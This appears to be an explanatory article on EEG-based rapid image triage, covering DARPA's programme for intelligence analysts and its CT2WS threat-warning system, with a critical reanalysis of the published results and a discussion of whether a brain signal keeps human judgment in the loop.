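# Preconscious EEG target detection and whether it keeps human judgment in the loop

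## How a computer can tell from brain signals that someone has seen a target

Preconscious EEG target detection uses a viewer's brain activity to search large numbers of images. The viewer wears a cap of electrodes and watches pictures go by at about ten a second. A computer records the brain's electrical response to each picture and uses it to identify which pictures contained what the viewer was looking for. The US military has paid for research on the technique since the mid-2000s, much of it through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The money went to systems for intelligence analysts, who have more satellite imagery than they can examine, and to a battlefield system meant to warn soldiers of threats. Civilian interest has continued, and *A Decade of Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Paradigm in Brain-Computer Interface* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes steadily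 growing attention to the method since 2015.

In an experiment at the engineering company Honeywell, seven military image analysts looked for surface-to-air missile sites in grey-scale satellite pictures (Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2008, *Rapid image analysis using neural signals*). The average picture covered more than 200 square kilometres. The researchers cut each one into tiles, or chips, of about 0.09 square kilometres and showed them in the same spot on a screen for a tenth of a second each, in bursts of about five seconds. At that pace, an analyst can view 200 square kilometres in a little under four minutes, not counting pauses. The analysts also pressed a key when they saw a missile site, but the computer gave the key press half the weight of the brain signal. It combined the two into a rough probability for each chip and drew the result as contours over the original picture,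 so that the analyst could zoom in on the hotspots.

### A small signal in a noisy recording

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes over hundredths of a second but shows only roughly where in the brain they arise. An event-related potential (ERP) is the change in voltage that follows a particular event, such as the appearance of a picture. The best known is the P300, a positive swing that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that is rare or relevant to the viewer's task. Its later part, called the P3b, is strongest over the parietal region, towards the back of the head.

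These responses are hard to see. Mathan and colleagues put ERPs at about 1 to 10 microvolts (millionths of a volt) and the background activity at 10 to 100 microvolts. A blink or a twitch of the face can hide the response completely.

Laboratories get round this by presenting the same kind of stimulus many times, lining up the recordings at the moment it appeared, and averaging them. Activity unrelated to the stimulus is positive on some showings and negative on others, so it tends to cancel out, while the response remains. The background shrinks with the square root of the number of showings, so a response of 5 microvolts in a background of 50 needs about a hundred showings before the two are the same size. Clean figures in the scientific literature come from such averages. For example, *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection* (Yang, Xiang and Huang, 2026)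 reports a mean P300 of about 3.5 microvolts after rare stimuli and 1.25 after common ones.

A system for searching images cannot work like this, because showing every chip a hundred times would take far more time than it saved. It has to classify each image from a single showing, which researchers call single-trial classification, and accuracy is much lower as a result. In *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding*, Ripoll, Andres and colleagues (2026) built a decoder to identify which of 200 pictures a person was looking at, where a guess would be right 0.5% of the time. The decoder was right 68.3% of the time after averaging 80 showings, and 16.8% of the time from a single showing. Identifying one picture out of 200 is much harder than sorting targets from non-targets, but the same noise makes both tasks harder.

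What makes a single showing usable at all is the number of electrodes. The method that Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues, in *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, describe is simple enough to write in one line. With 64 electrodes and about 100 readings from each, the second after a picture appears yields some 6,400 numbers. The computer divides that second into ten slices of 100 milliseconds and calculates

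score = Σₖ vₖ (Σᵢ wₖᵢ xₖᵢ)

where xₖᵢ is the voltage at electrode i during slice k. The inner sum combines the electrodes within a slice, using the weights w that best separate targets from non-targets in that slice. The outer sum combines the ten slices, using a second set of weights v. Both sets come from a training session with pictures whose contents the researchers already know. Nothing limits the calculation to the P300. In one viewer whose data Sajda and colleagues plot, useful differences turned up over the front of the head at 300 to 400 milliseconds, over the parietal region at 500 to 700, and at the front again after 800. The formula contains no description of a missile site or of anything else in the pictures. It describes how one person's scalp voltages differ when that person has noticed something.

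### What a person can take in at ten pictures a second

Rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) means showing images one after another in the same place, usually at 5 to 12 a second in this field. People normally move their eyes three or four times a second, so the viewer has no time to search each picture and must judge it from a single glance.

The Honeywell group took encouragement from a well-known experiment by Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), reported in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*. Subjects saw an unfamiliar photograph for 20 milliseconds and had to respond if it contained an animal and hold still if it did not. About 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, the ERPs for the two cases diverged, with a negative voltage developing over the front of the head only when there was no animal. Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the brain can complete the visual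 processing for this task in under 150 milliseconds, well before the subject's hand moves.

That result supports rapid streams less strongly than it appears to. Mathan and colleagues describe the experiment as a sequence of scenes shown for 20 milliseconds each, but Thorpe and colleagues flashed single photographs with nothing after them. In a stream, each new picture interferes with the brain's processing of the one before, which is called masking. *Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation* cites an estimate that having no mask helps about as much as 100 milliseconds of extra viewing.

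Better evidence comes from experiments that show pictures in a stream. Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, showed people six or twelve new photographs in a row and asked whether one of them matched a short description such as "swan" or "traffic jam". Viewers beat chance even at 13 milliseconds per picture, and improved as the time rose to 80 milliseconds. Ordinary photographs are imperfect masks, since a patch of open sky hides little of the previous picture, so results at the shortest times may overstate how quickly people can recognize a picture. This is mostly not a concern at a tenth of a second per picture.

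People get the gist of a scene from such a glance. In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) showed 22 students photographs for between 27 and 500 milliseconds, each followed by a mask, and let them type whatever they had seen. The students reported shape and shading at shorter exposures than they reported objects and kinds of scene. Sajda and colleagues give the example that after 50 milliseconds a viewer may know that there was a car, but perhaps not which model.

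Showing pictures faster also makes targets harder for the computer to detect. Ripoll and colleagues found that at five pictures a second, a one-second stretch of EEG carries traces of five different pictures, and at ten a second the overlap must be worse. *A Cascade xDAWN EEGNet Structure for Unified Visual evoked Related Potential Detection* reports that its classifier's success rate, averaged over targets and non-targets, was 0.81 at five pictures a second and 0.65 at twenty. Guessing would give 0.5.

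A key press is simpler to use than an electrode cap but harder to match to the right picture, because people's reaction times vary. At ten pictures a second, a variation of 200 milliseconds is enough to put the key press two pictures off. Sajda and colleagues add that a viewer who has to act may think too hard and let doubtful pictures pass. But Mathan and colleagues note that the key press works better than the EEG for some people, which is one reason they used both. The brain response is "preconscious" at least in the sense that it comes before the key press. Neuroscientists disagree about whether it also comes before the viewer is aware of the target.

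### What the P300 responds to

Most of what researchers know about the P300 comes from the "oddball" task, in which a person watches or listens for an occasional target among many repetitions of something else. *Updating P300*, a review by Polich (2007), reports that the response grows as targets become rarer. This is partly an effect of spacing. The response shrinks when targets follow each other closely, and rarity stops making a difference when six to eight seconds or more separate them. In a fast stream, a second missile site may therefore produce a weaker signal simply because it appears just after the first.

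Relevance matters as much as rarity, and the instructions determine what is relevant. *Fuzzy Decision-Making Fuser (FDMF) for Integrating Human-Machine Autonomous (HMA) Systems* describes an experiment in which people watched indoor and outdoor scenes at five a second, looking for stairs, containers, posters, chairs or doors, depending on the block. The same photograph of a chair beside a container could therefore be a target in one block and a non-target in another. Viewers also don't have to respond physically. The volunteers in *EEGFaceSem* (2026) only noted matches mentally, and their averaged recordings still showed a P300 from about 250 to 600 milliseconds.

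The P300 carries very little information about the object and does not encode what it is, let alone whether it is hostile. *Event-related potential alterations in fragile X syndrome* summarises the standard view that the P3b depends on task relevance and on how probable the target is, not on the physical features of the stimulus. A chair evokes it if the task is to find chairs. A rare and startling picture that is not a target can also evoke a related wave, the P3a, which a classifier may mistake for a response to a target.

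The whole EEG carries more information than the P300 alone, as the decoder of Ripoll and colleagues shows. Later systems may extract more from it than a yes or a no, but the triage systems were not designed to. Sajda and colleagues say they aim only to distinguish two brain states, "something of interest" and "nothing of interest", and do not attempt to read what the viewer saw.

It is also too early to call the P300 a decision, because its function is unsettled. The usual account places it after the brain has categorised the stimulus and before the brain selects a response. Polich wrote in 2007 that how and why the brain produces it "remains elusive". The most influential theory holds that the P300 reflects an update to the person's mental model of the situation. Yang and colleagues recently found support for that theory when a classifier trained on the brain's response to oddballs also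 worked on a memory task, and vice versa, but they also list several experiments that count against it. Sajda and colleagues prefer to call the P300 an orienting response, a shift of attention towards something.

### Hits, false alarms and what they leave out

A few measures recur in every trial of these systems, and an invented example can illustrate them. Two of ten image chips show missile sites, and the computer's scores rank those two first and fourth. If the computer flags the top four chips, it gets two hits and two false alarms. If it flags only the top three, it misses one site. Precision is the share of flagged chips that contain a target, so flagging four gives a precision of two out of four, or 50%.

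AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the whole ranking, regardless of where the cutoff is set. It is the chance that a random target scores above a random non-target. The ten chips allow 16 pairings of a site with an empty chip. The top-ranked site scores above all eight empty chips and the other site scores above six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or about 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

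A system can have a high AUROC but very low precision when targets are rare. Suppose the same two sites lie among 802 chips, and the system again catches both and wrongly flags a quarter of the empty ones. The AUROC is the same, but the analyst now has 202 flagged chips and only two missile sites, a precision of 1%. Mathan and Whitlow (2006), in *Neurophysiologically Driven Image Triage*, reported AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91 for two volunteers looking for ships, but they tested on roughly equal numbers of recordings with and without a ship, so those scores don't show how precise the system would be when ships are rare. They acknowledged that image triage is a fast first sort that accepts false alarms in order to miss few targets. It relies on a second look, in which someone carefully inspects each flagged image before anyone acts on it.

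The P300 bears on detection alone, so a hit means only that something of the sort the viewer was looking for is there. Identifying it is a further step. The missile sites in the Honeywell study were a few launchers in a radial arrangement with paths between them, and a decoy or an abandoned site could look the same from above. Judging what may be done about a site also depends on who controls it, who is near it and what the rules allow, and little of that is visible in an image chip.

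Writers on autonomous weapons usually say that a person is in the loop if the machine cannot act without their approval, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody can intervene. An analyst who zooms in on a hotspot and decides what to report is clearly in the loop. A neural trigger, a design in which the brain signal itself starts an attack with no second look, is harder to classify. The machine cannot act without the person's brain signal, but it is unclear whether the person has approved anything.

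Does someone whose brain response picks out a target still exercise human judgment over what happens to it, or are they just another sensor? If that depends on the steps between the signal and the attack, what must those steps be?

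## Image triage for intelligence analysts

Intelligence satellites produce pictures faster than agencies can train people to examine them. In 2005 DARPA started a programme called Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts to speed up broad-area search, in which an analyst zooms in on a picture of a large area and scrolls across it looking for aircraft, tanks or missile sites. Seffers, in *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence*, quotes the programme's manager, Todd Hughes, calling the job "quite frankly, not very interesting". Industry and government had spent heavily on automatic target recognition, but no software at the time could keep up with demand.

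The programme had three phases. The University of California San Diego (UCSD) led a team in phase one, and *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team* (Makeig, 2007) describes its system and trial in unusual detail. Honeywell, which ran the missile-site experiment with seven military analysts, had a $4 million contract, according to Army Technology. By the last phase, three teams were competing. Teledyne Technologies combined EEG with eye tracking, Honeywell combined it with key presses, and a team from Columbia University and the company Neuromatters combined it with computer vision. All three teams installed their prototypes in a testbed at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government and was to take over whatever proved useful.

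None of the trials published by Honeywell, Columbia and UCSD compares EEG alone with ordinary search, so a gain in speed or accuracy could come from the brain signal or from whatever the team paired with it.

### Cutting up the picture

Every system of this kind begins by cutting the picture into chips, and it is hard to choose a good order for showing them. A nuclear power station may look like any other large building from above, and an experienced analyst finds it by following power lines and searching near water. Showing the chips in random order removes those clues. It also makes small timing errors more serious. The UCSD team showed 12 chips a second, or one every 83 milliseconds, so a classifier could easily attribute a response to the chip before or after the right one. In random order, that chip may come from the far side of the picture. Showing the chips in strips, which analysts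 call "mowing the lawn", keeps neighbouring chips together but gives viewers motion sickness.

The UCSD team arranged the chips in groups of seven, six around one, and showed the chips in each group in random order before moving to the next group. Seven groups made a patch of 49 chips, which filled one burst of about four seconds. Seven patches made a larger patch, and so on up to 7⁵, or 16,807 chips. Each chip was sharp in the middle, with the rest of the satellite picture squeezed into a faint, blurred border so that the viewer kept some sense of place. Because of the grouping, a classifier that is off by one chip usually still points close to the target, and an analyst who zooms in there will probably see it.

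Some targets are split between two chips. Overlapping the chips helps, but the viewer then sees some of the ground twice, so the search takes longer. Targets near the edge of a chip are a problem even when they are complete. Sajda and colleagues found that the EEG response weakens substantially as the target moves away from the centre of the viewer's gaze.

The order of the chips also affects which targets people miss. In an experiment that Makeig reports, eight people looked for animals in streams of 20 pictures a second. The number of targets that all eight detected was 15 times what it would have been if their errors had been independent. People missed more targets when the pictures just before and after the target were visually surprising, for example because the brightness changed abruptly. When the researchers reordered streams that everyone had got right to put surprising pictures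 next to the target, a new group of viewers missed more. A second viewer watching the same stream would therefore be a poor safeguard, since they would tend to miss the same targets.

Finding one target also makes it harder to notice the next. Psychologists call this the attentional blink, and the UCSD team found that it can last more than half a second, or about six chips at the rate they showed them. Missile launchers and helipads tend to come in clusters, so the blink matters more in real imagery than in most laboratory experiments.

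### From scalp voltages to a ranked list

Columbia's group calls its system cortically coupled computer vision. Software first analyses the whole satellite picture, picks out likely target locations and cuts a chip around each one. The analyst puts on a cap with 64 electrodes and watches 25 to 35 blocks of practice chips to train the classifier on that person's responses. The practice chips don't have to show the kind of target the analyst will search for later.

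The real chips follow, usually in blocks of 100 with fewer than five targets in each. Viewers lose focus if targets are too common or too rare, so the software mixes in empty chips, or distractors, to get the proportion right. The software scores the viewer's response to each chip and sorts the chips by score. The list then goes to RemoteView, a program imagery analysts already use, where a toolbar lets the analyst jump from one ranked place to the next. The analyst can still pan, zoom and mark objects anywhere in the picture, including places not on the list.

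The software calculates the scores with the two-stage sum given earlier, first across electrodes and then across time, which the group calls hierarchical discriminant component analysis. Each of the ten 100-millisecond windows has its own electrode weights because the pattern over the scalp changes during the response.

The method uses two stages because a single stage would have too many weights to estimate from the available data. A separate weight for every electrode at every reading would mean about 6,400 weights, and the practice session may contain only 50 or so targets. Keeping the electrode weights fixed within each window reduces the total to 650, with 64 weights for each of the ten windows and ten more to combine the windows.

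The software sets the 64 electrode weights for a window using Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard technique that finds the combination of electrodes that best separates targets from non-targets, relative to the scatter within each group. Every reading in the window counts as a separate example, so 50 pictures with ten readings each give 500 examples. These examples are not independent, but they show how much the voltage fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the target. Logistic regression, another standard technique, then sets the ten window weights.

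Sajda and colleagues chose this method because it is fast, although they had more accurate ones. In 14 recordings from five viewers, its AUROC averaged 0.76. A method that also used changes in the strength of the brain's rhythms reached 0.91, but it was too slow to run while the viewer watched.

The UCSD team used up to 256 electrodes and independent component analysis, which separates the mixed signals at the scalp into sources that vary independently. They found that many sources in different parts of the brain carried some information, most of it around 350 and 550 milliseconds after the chip appeared, so there was no single "flicker of recognition". Some of the useful sources were eye movements, so the classifier was not detecting brain responses alone.

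### Sharing the work with computer vision

Sajda and colleagues define triage as a sorting problem. Given a set of images D, the aim is to find the reordering T that maximizes

U(T(D)) − λ C(T(D))

where U is higher the closer the interesting images are to the front, C is the cost of the sorting, mainly in time, and λ sets how much the cost matters. What counts as interesting depends on who is searching and when. A person and a computer can both do some of the reordering, and the group describes three ways of dividing it between them.

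One approach is to run computer vision first, which only works if someone can tell the computer what the target looks like. Columbia's partners at Siemens described objects as combinations of simpler shapes, such as an airfield made of straight strips and buildings, with the buildings made of lines. They set the software to miss very few targets, which meant many false alarms, and used the viewer's brain responses to weed those out.

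The EEG step can also come first, which suits a search where nobody has described the target in advance. The viewer browses a sample of the images, and the EEG scores become rough labels of "interesting" and "not interesting". The software treats the whole collection as a network in which similar-looking images are linked, and spreads the labels along the links until every image has a score. Because the EEG is often wrong, the software also reverses labels that fit badly with an image's neighbours. No person has seen most of the scored images, and the software can override the viewer's response to the rest.

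In the remaining arrangement, the two run in parallel and the software merges their results, either by pooling the raw measurements or by combining two finished scores. Sajda and colleagues report trials of only the two sequential arrangements.

### How much faster the analysts were

The programme's best-known result is a sixfold gain in speed. Honeywell advertised a system "up to six times faster", according to Microwave Journal's *Honeywell technology to help US military rapidly analyze intelligence*. Seffers cites programme documents on a phase-two test in which 12 Defense Department analysts improved by at least 600% when searching images covering 225 to 300 square kilometres for missile sites and urban helipads.

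Honeywell's published experiment shows how such a figure can arise. Mathan and colleagues report that their seven analysts covered 0.86 square kilometres a second with the triage system, against 0.15 with a conventional mapping program and no time limit. But 0.86 is just the speed at which the system displayed images. Each image chip covered 0.09 square kilometres, and six analysts saw ten chips a second, or 0.9 square kilometres. The seventh did badly at that pace in training and worked at 150 milliseconds a chip, or 0.6 square kilometres a second. The average across all seven is 0.86.

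The figure therefore seems to leave out the pauses between bursts and the time the analyst spent checking hotspots afterwards. In the UCSD trial, the bursts would have taken about 24 minutes to show back to back, but the sessions lasted 41 minutes on average. If Honeywell's analysts paused as much, their advantage would shrink from nearly sixfold to a little over threefold, even without counting the time spent checking. That would still be a large gain, and it fits better with Hughes's forecast before the final tests that the technique would "at least double" an analyst's speed.

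Triage did not obviously reduce accuracy. The triage system put a hotspot over 96% of the missile sites, while the analysts found 87% by ordinary search. False alarms averaged 3.9 with triage and 0.8 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with only seven people the experiment could have missed a real one. The two percentages are also not quite comparable, because a site counted as found in the triage condition if a hotspot overlapped it, whether or not the analyst would have recognized it on zooming in. Analysts checking the hotspots could miss some of those sites, but they would presumably also reject most of the false alarms.

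The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the EEG. The system combined it with key presses, and Mathan and colleagues give no results for either one alone.

In Columbia's main trial, five people looked for missile sites in a picture of 27,552 by 16,324 pixels without pressing any keys. Computer vision software first narrowed the search to the 40 most promising places. The team mixed image chips of those places with 760 distractors and showed all 800 at five a second. Sorting the 40 candidates by EEG roughly halved the false positives compared with computer vision alone. However, that result assumes a cutoff just low enough to keep every real site, which nobody could choose without already knowing where the sites were.

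The participants then worked through the ranked list and found sites about four times as fast as when they searched the picture without help, with fewer false alarms. This result compares computer vision and EEG together with unaided search. A better comparison would be with an analyst who looked through only the 40 places the software had picked, but the trial had no such condition. Showing 800 chips at five a second takes 160 seconds, not counting breaks. In that time, an analyst could have looked at each of the 40 places for four seconds, without wearing a cap or training a classifier, so the EEG may have contributed very little to the fourfold gain.

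A separate test, in which EEG came first, shows what the brain signal achieved alone. Viewers watched tiles from a satellite picture at ten a second and looked for helipads. Of the 20 tiles that the EEG ranked highest, 45% were false positives. After the software spread and corrected the labels, the figure fell to 15%. Elsewhere in the same paper, Sajda and colleagues give the error rate of EEG alone as about 65%, and they do not explain why it differs from the 45%. Even 45% may be too low for a real search, because the team centred each helipad in its tile, which a real search could not do.

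### Who found the helipads

Of the three trials, the UCSD trial is the most informative about what the analyst contributed. Three NGA analysts looked for helipads in part of a satellite image. The team had chosen that part because it contained many helipads, and had doubled the magnification to make them easier to see. After every burst of 49 chips, the analyst pressed a button to report no target, one target or more than one.

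Makeig gives these results for the three analysts:

| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shown | 16,366 | 16,813 | 16,806 |
| Targets found | 93 of 106 | 103 of 114 | 100 of 114 |
| False positives | 5,149 | 1,859 | 2,153 |
| AUROC, all bursts | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, correctly answered bursts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AUROC, correctly answered bursts with a target | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

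On average, the system found 99 of 111 targets and produced 3,054 false positives, a precision of about 3%. That is reasonable for a first sort, since it rules out four-fifths of the chips and leaves the rest for a second look, but it would be unacceptable in a system that acted on the flags directly. The trial doesn't show whether triage was faster than ordinary search. When the same analysts searched a similar area in the usual way, they found only 28 of 113 helipads on average. However, the team realized it needed this comparison just before the analysts arrived, and suspected that its instructions had made them rush.

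The AUROC falls from 0.97 to about 0.67 when the bursts without a target are left out, because the scores also depended on the analyst's button press. If the analyst reported no target, the software set the scores of all 49 chips to zero, regardless of the EEG. The team did this because scoring those bursts by EEG produced too many false positives. If the analyst reported one target, the software scaled the 49 scores to add up to one, and if more than one, to four.

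Now consider only the bursts that the analyst answered correctly. Every chip from an empty burst has a score of zero, and every target is in a burst that the analyst had reported. A target therefore beats any chip from an empty burst automatically. The EEG only matters when a target competes with the empty chips in bursts that also held targets, and there it won about 67% of the time. If f is the share of empty chips that came from empty bursts, then

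0.97 ≈ f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.67

which gives an f of about 0.91. Replacing the EEG with a coin toss means replacing 0.67 with 0.5, and the total falls only to about 0.95. The analyst's answers account for nearly all of the impressive figure.

The counts of hits and false alarms probably depend even less on the EEG. Each analyst's hits and false positives add up to almost exactly the number of chips in a whole number of bursts. Analyst 3 had 100 hits and 2,153 false positives, or 2,253 flagged chips, and 46 bursts of 49 chips make 2,254. The totals for the other two are within two chips of 107 bursts and 40 bursts. This would happen if the team counted every chip with a score above zero, meaning every chip in every burst where the analyst had reported a target. Makeig does not describe the count that way, but the numbers are hard to explain otherwise. On this reading, the 99 targets were "found"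 because a person pressed a button to report having just seen one. The analysts' answers alone would give an average AUROC of 0.85 over all bursts, and the EEG raised it to 0.88.

The analyst's answer narrows the search to a patch of 49 chips, and the EEG gives a rough idea of which chip to look at first. The EEG did this much better in the training sessions, where the AUROC within correctly answered bursts that held a target was 0.80, 0.97 and 0.93 for the three analysts. Those bursts never held more than one target. In the test, which was closer to an analyst's real work, many helipads were faint or cut off at the edge of a chip, and 11 of the 45 bursts with targets had more than three. The team thought these differences were probably the main reasons the EEG did worse in the test.

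The trial offers weak evidence that the response is not specific to one kind of object. The classifiers for analysts 2 and 3 were trained on aeroplanes and analyst 1's on helipads, yet analyst 1's was no better at finding helipads. However, analyst 1 also made many more false reports, and three people are too few to separate the two effects.

### What became of the programme

The final competition between Teledyne, Honeywell and Columbia took place in the summer before Seffers wrote, near the end of the programme's planned six years. NGA was then to spend up to six months analysing the results before deciding which of the prototypes, if any, to field. There is no public sign that it fielded one. An intelligence agency might not announce this, but NGA's later projects suggest its interest in brain signals had shifted from finding targets to studying analysts.

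In 2023, NGA selected HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, to develop SENSE, a tool meant to measure how AI tools affect their users' performance (HRL Laboratories, *HRL to Make SENSE of Analyst Neuro-Ergonomics*, 2023). NGA has also invited proposals for GEOCOG, a project to develop cheap, unobtrusive ways of estimating analysts' mental states while they work with machines. Its manager, Joeanna Arthur, wants to know whether new technology helps the person doing the analysis. By 2025, the agency also had an AI system for the imagery itself, called NGA Maven (Breaking Defense, 2025).

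The developers also turned to other work. Paul Sajda and Neuromatters had spent eight years on rapid image review with the intelligence community, according to BAE Systems' *Inside the Analyst's Mind*. LIINC, Sajda's laboratory at Columbia, now describes the triage system as its first and works on "opportunistic" interfaces, which use people's ordinary responses to their surroundings. The UCSD team had doubted from the start that rapid triage would be the main use of EEG. Makeig predicted in 2007 that EEG would be most valuable to analysts in an untested combination of monitoring, classification and feedback, used to train them and keep them alert.

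## DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System

DARPA also tried to use the technique on the battlefield. Like an analyst, a soldier on watch has too much ground to search, but the soldier's scene is live and the targets move and hide. The Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, or CT2WS, recorded the scene with a wide-angle camera and used software to pick out anything unusual. It then used an operator's EEG to separate real targets from birds and swaying branches. In 2012 DARPA announced that the system recognized 91% of targets with five false alarms an hour. DARPA published too little about the tests to show how much the brain signal contributed to this result.

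### From binoculars to a tripod

DARPA's *Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System* (2007) is a notice inviting companies and universities to a workshop on the planned programme. DARPA wanted a "breakthrough in soldier-portable visual threat warning devices" that would combine wide-angle optics, cameras with very high pixel counts, image-processing software, brain signals and low-power electronics. DARPA doubted that any one organization could do all of this and refused to fund teams that covered only part of it.

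Work began in 2008 with at least two teams. Northrop Grumman had a contract worth $6.7 million for the first 12 months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Electronic binoculars from Northrop Grumman team to detect threats through brain activity* (2008). Its design, HORNET, put the electrodes inside the soldier's helmet. Michael House, the project manager, said that a soldier's subconscious might detect a threat the conscious mind was not registering, and that the brain signals would also help train the software. One of House's main goals was to reduce false alarms.

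HRL Laboratories, which Boeing and General Motors own, led the other team. Its first prototype had a field of view of 20 by 20 degrees, and the team tested it at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Microwave Journal reported that HRL planned to widen the field of view to 120 by 20 degrees in the second phase. HRL Laboratories' *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011) announced a further 15-month contract and claimed that the system had outperformed expert users of binoculars in desert and tropical tests, but gave no figures.

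HRL was still describing a device worn on the head, but the system in DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012) was bulkier. It had a tripod-mounted 120-megapixel video camera with a 120-degree field of view, a separate EEG cap, and software running on laptops or larger computers. DARPA tested it in desert at Yuma, tropical terrain in Hawaii, and open country at Camp Roberts, California. After a final demonstration to Army officials at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, DARPA began transferring the technology to the Army's Night Vision Lab.

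### How the software and the operator shared the work

The software had to choose what to show because the camera recorded far more than anyone could view, even at ten pictures a second. HRL gives 256 by 256 pixels as a typical size for an image chip. Cutting one 120-megapixel frame into chips of that size would produce about 1,830, which would take three minutes to show. In that time, a person on foot could cross a gap between two trees and disappear.

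*System for surveillance by integrating radar with a panoramic staring sensor* (2017), a patent for a related system, describes one way of doing this. The software watches the scene for about 50 frames and builds a statistical model of what it normally looks like. It then compares each new frame with the model, groups mismatched pixels into rectangles, and scores each rectangle by how far it departs from the model. About every 30 seconds, it passes on the highest-scoring rectangles as short video clips.

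The score measures how unusual something is, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. A passing bird can score highly, while a sniper who was already lying still when the software built its model might not score at all.

The operator then puts on the cap and watches the clips in a rapid stream. A classifier scores and ranks the clips much as it does for analysts. The system can also drop clips that score below a threshold, so the operator never gets a longer look at them.

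Choosing a good order for the stream is hard, as it is with satellite pictures. A jump from bright sky to shadowed ground can evoke a P300 even if neither picture contains a target. Khosla, Huber and Bhattacharyya (2014), in *System for optimal rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP)*, propose showing similar pictures consecutively. Their software estimates how similar two pictures are, checks its estimates against the viewer's brain responses, and reorders the stream to reduce false P300s.

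Sweeping across the scene row by row also keeps similar chips together, but it bunches the targets, because people and vehicles often cluster. The viewer may then miss all but the first target because of the attentional blink. Khosla, Keegan and Martin (2016), in *Optimal Rapid Serial Visual Presentation (RSVP) Spacing and Fusion*, recommend sweeping the scene several times and taking different chips on each pass, such as every third chip on each of three passes.

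They also suggest taking the most obvious targets out of the stream. In one field test, the software had selected chips so well that a sequence of 50 contained six targets on average, which is a lot for a brain response that depends on targets being rare. Accepting every chip that the software gave a probability above 0.53 would have removed 54.2% of the targets from the stream, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%, and left 2.75 targets per sequence. The software would have detected the removed targets without the operator's brain responses, which would have mattered only for the rest.

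HRL's design also gave the operator a second look at the clips that passed the EEG threshold. In *Graphical display and user-interface for high-speed triage of potential items of interest*, an HRL patent from the CT2WS contract, these clips appear as tiles on a screen, with the highest-scoring one at the top left. The operator clicks on the tiles that show a target. If a clip is unclear, the operator can switch to live video or see where the tile lies in the whole scene, and if the software keeps flagging a tree in the wind, the operator can tell it to stop. Huber, Khosla and colleagues (2013), in *A low-bandwidth graphical user interface for high-speed triage of potential items*, write that this "threat chip display" is meant to help a person confirm actual threats. The design does not include firing a weapon, and although the P300 affects what the operator looks at, the operator decides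 what counts as a target.

### What the cap can and cannot explain

DARPA reported these results:

| System | False alarms an hour | Targets recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and software | 810 | Not given |
| Camera, software and an operator wearing the EEG cap | 5 | 91% |
| The same with a commercial radar | Not given | 100% |

The operator and the cap together removed 805 of the 810 false alarms, a cut of 99.4%. If the tests were short and the remaining five false alarms came from a single hour, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 an hour, which would still be a cut of more than 98%.

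However, the 810 false alarms probably make the software look worse than it was. Designers who know that a person will check the results can let the software flag anything remotely suspicious. If it had to work alone, they would choose a stricter setting, with fewer false alarms and more missed targets. DARPA reported results for only one setting, so its figures don't show how well the software could have done without a person.

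The cap can't explain the detection rate in the same way. It comes after the software, so it cannot find a target that the software missed. The share of targets that the whole system recognizes is

R = c × k

where c is the share that the software picks out and k is the share of those that the operator and cap keep. If R is 0.91, neither c nor k can be lower than 0.91. If the software picked out 96% of the targets, for example, the operator and cap must have lost about 5% of those. At any given setting of the software, adding the cap can only leave the detection rate unchanged or reduce it. It can still help indirectly, because a filter that removes most of the false alarms lets the designers choose a more sensitive setting.

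Radar can find targets that the camera and software miss. The radar patent reports a field test in which people and vehicles carrying GPS recorders moved about in front of the camera, some trying to avoid being seen. The test included 268 events across several 45-minute scenarios. CT2WS detected 84% of them, and the Cerberus Scout, a commercial system in which radar directs a movable camera, detected 41%. HRL's combination of radar and wide camera detected 95%, although HRL calculated that figure from recordings rather than measuring it live.

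If the CT2WS and the Scout had missed targets independently, together they would have found about 91%. The combination may have done better because its camera was already recording the whole scene. A Scout operator has to turn the camera towards each radar contact, and the target may have moved by then. The patent reports lower results than DARPA's 91% and 100% and has no data on false alarms. DARPA once wrote that its system identified "up to" 91% of targets, so 91% may be the best result from several tests.

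### A suspiciously good filter

DARPA's figures would require an extremely accurate brain signal if the EEG did all the filtering. At least 91% of the targets that the software picked out must have scored above the cutoff, and 99.4% of its false alarms must have scored below it. A randomly chosen target from this group would therefore score higher than a randomly chosen false alarm at least 0.91 × 0.994, or 90%, of the time, which means the AUROC is at least 0.90. If the target also scores higher in half of the remaining comparisons, as expected by chance, the AUROC is about 0.95.

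HRL's published EEG results are much weaker. Khosla and colleagues tested one volunteer on video from Yuma and got an AUROC of 0.60 when they showed the chips in the ordinary order. It rose to 0.64 with three sweeps of the scene, and to 0.72 when they also removed the obvious targets. They chose crowded footage to show the benefit of spacing, so EEG would probably score higher on an easier scene. The method that Columbia used live also fell well short of 0.90.

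Several things could explain the better results in the 2012 tests. The scenes may have been easier, or the system may have combined responses to several showings of the same target. The five false alarms may also be the ones left after the operator had checked the flagged clips on the threat chip display. DARPA credits "EEG-based human filtering", but it describes the effect of adding a person who wears an EEG cap. If that person was also clicking on tiles, ordinary inspection could account for much of the improvement.

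### What counts as a target event

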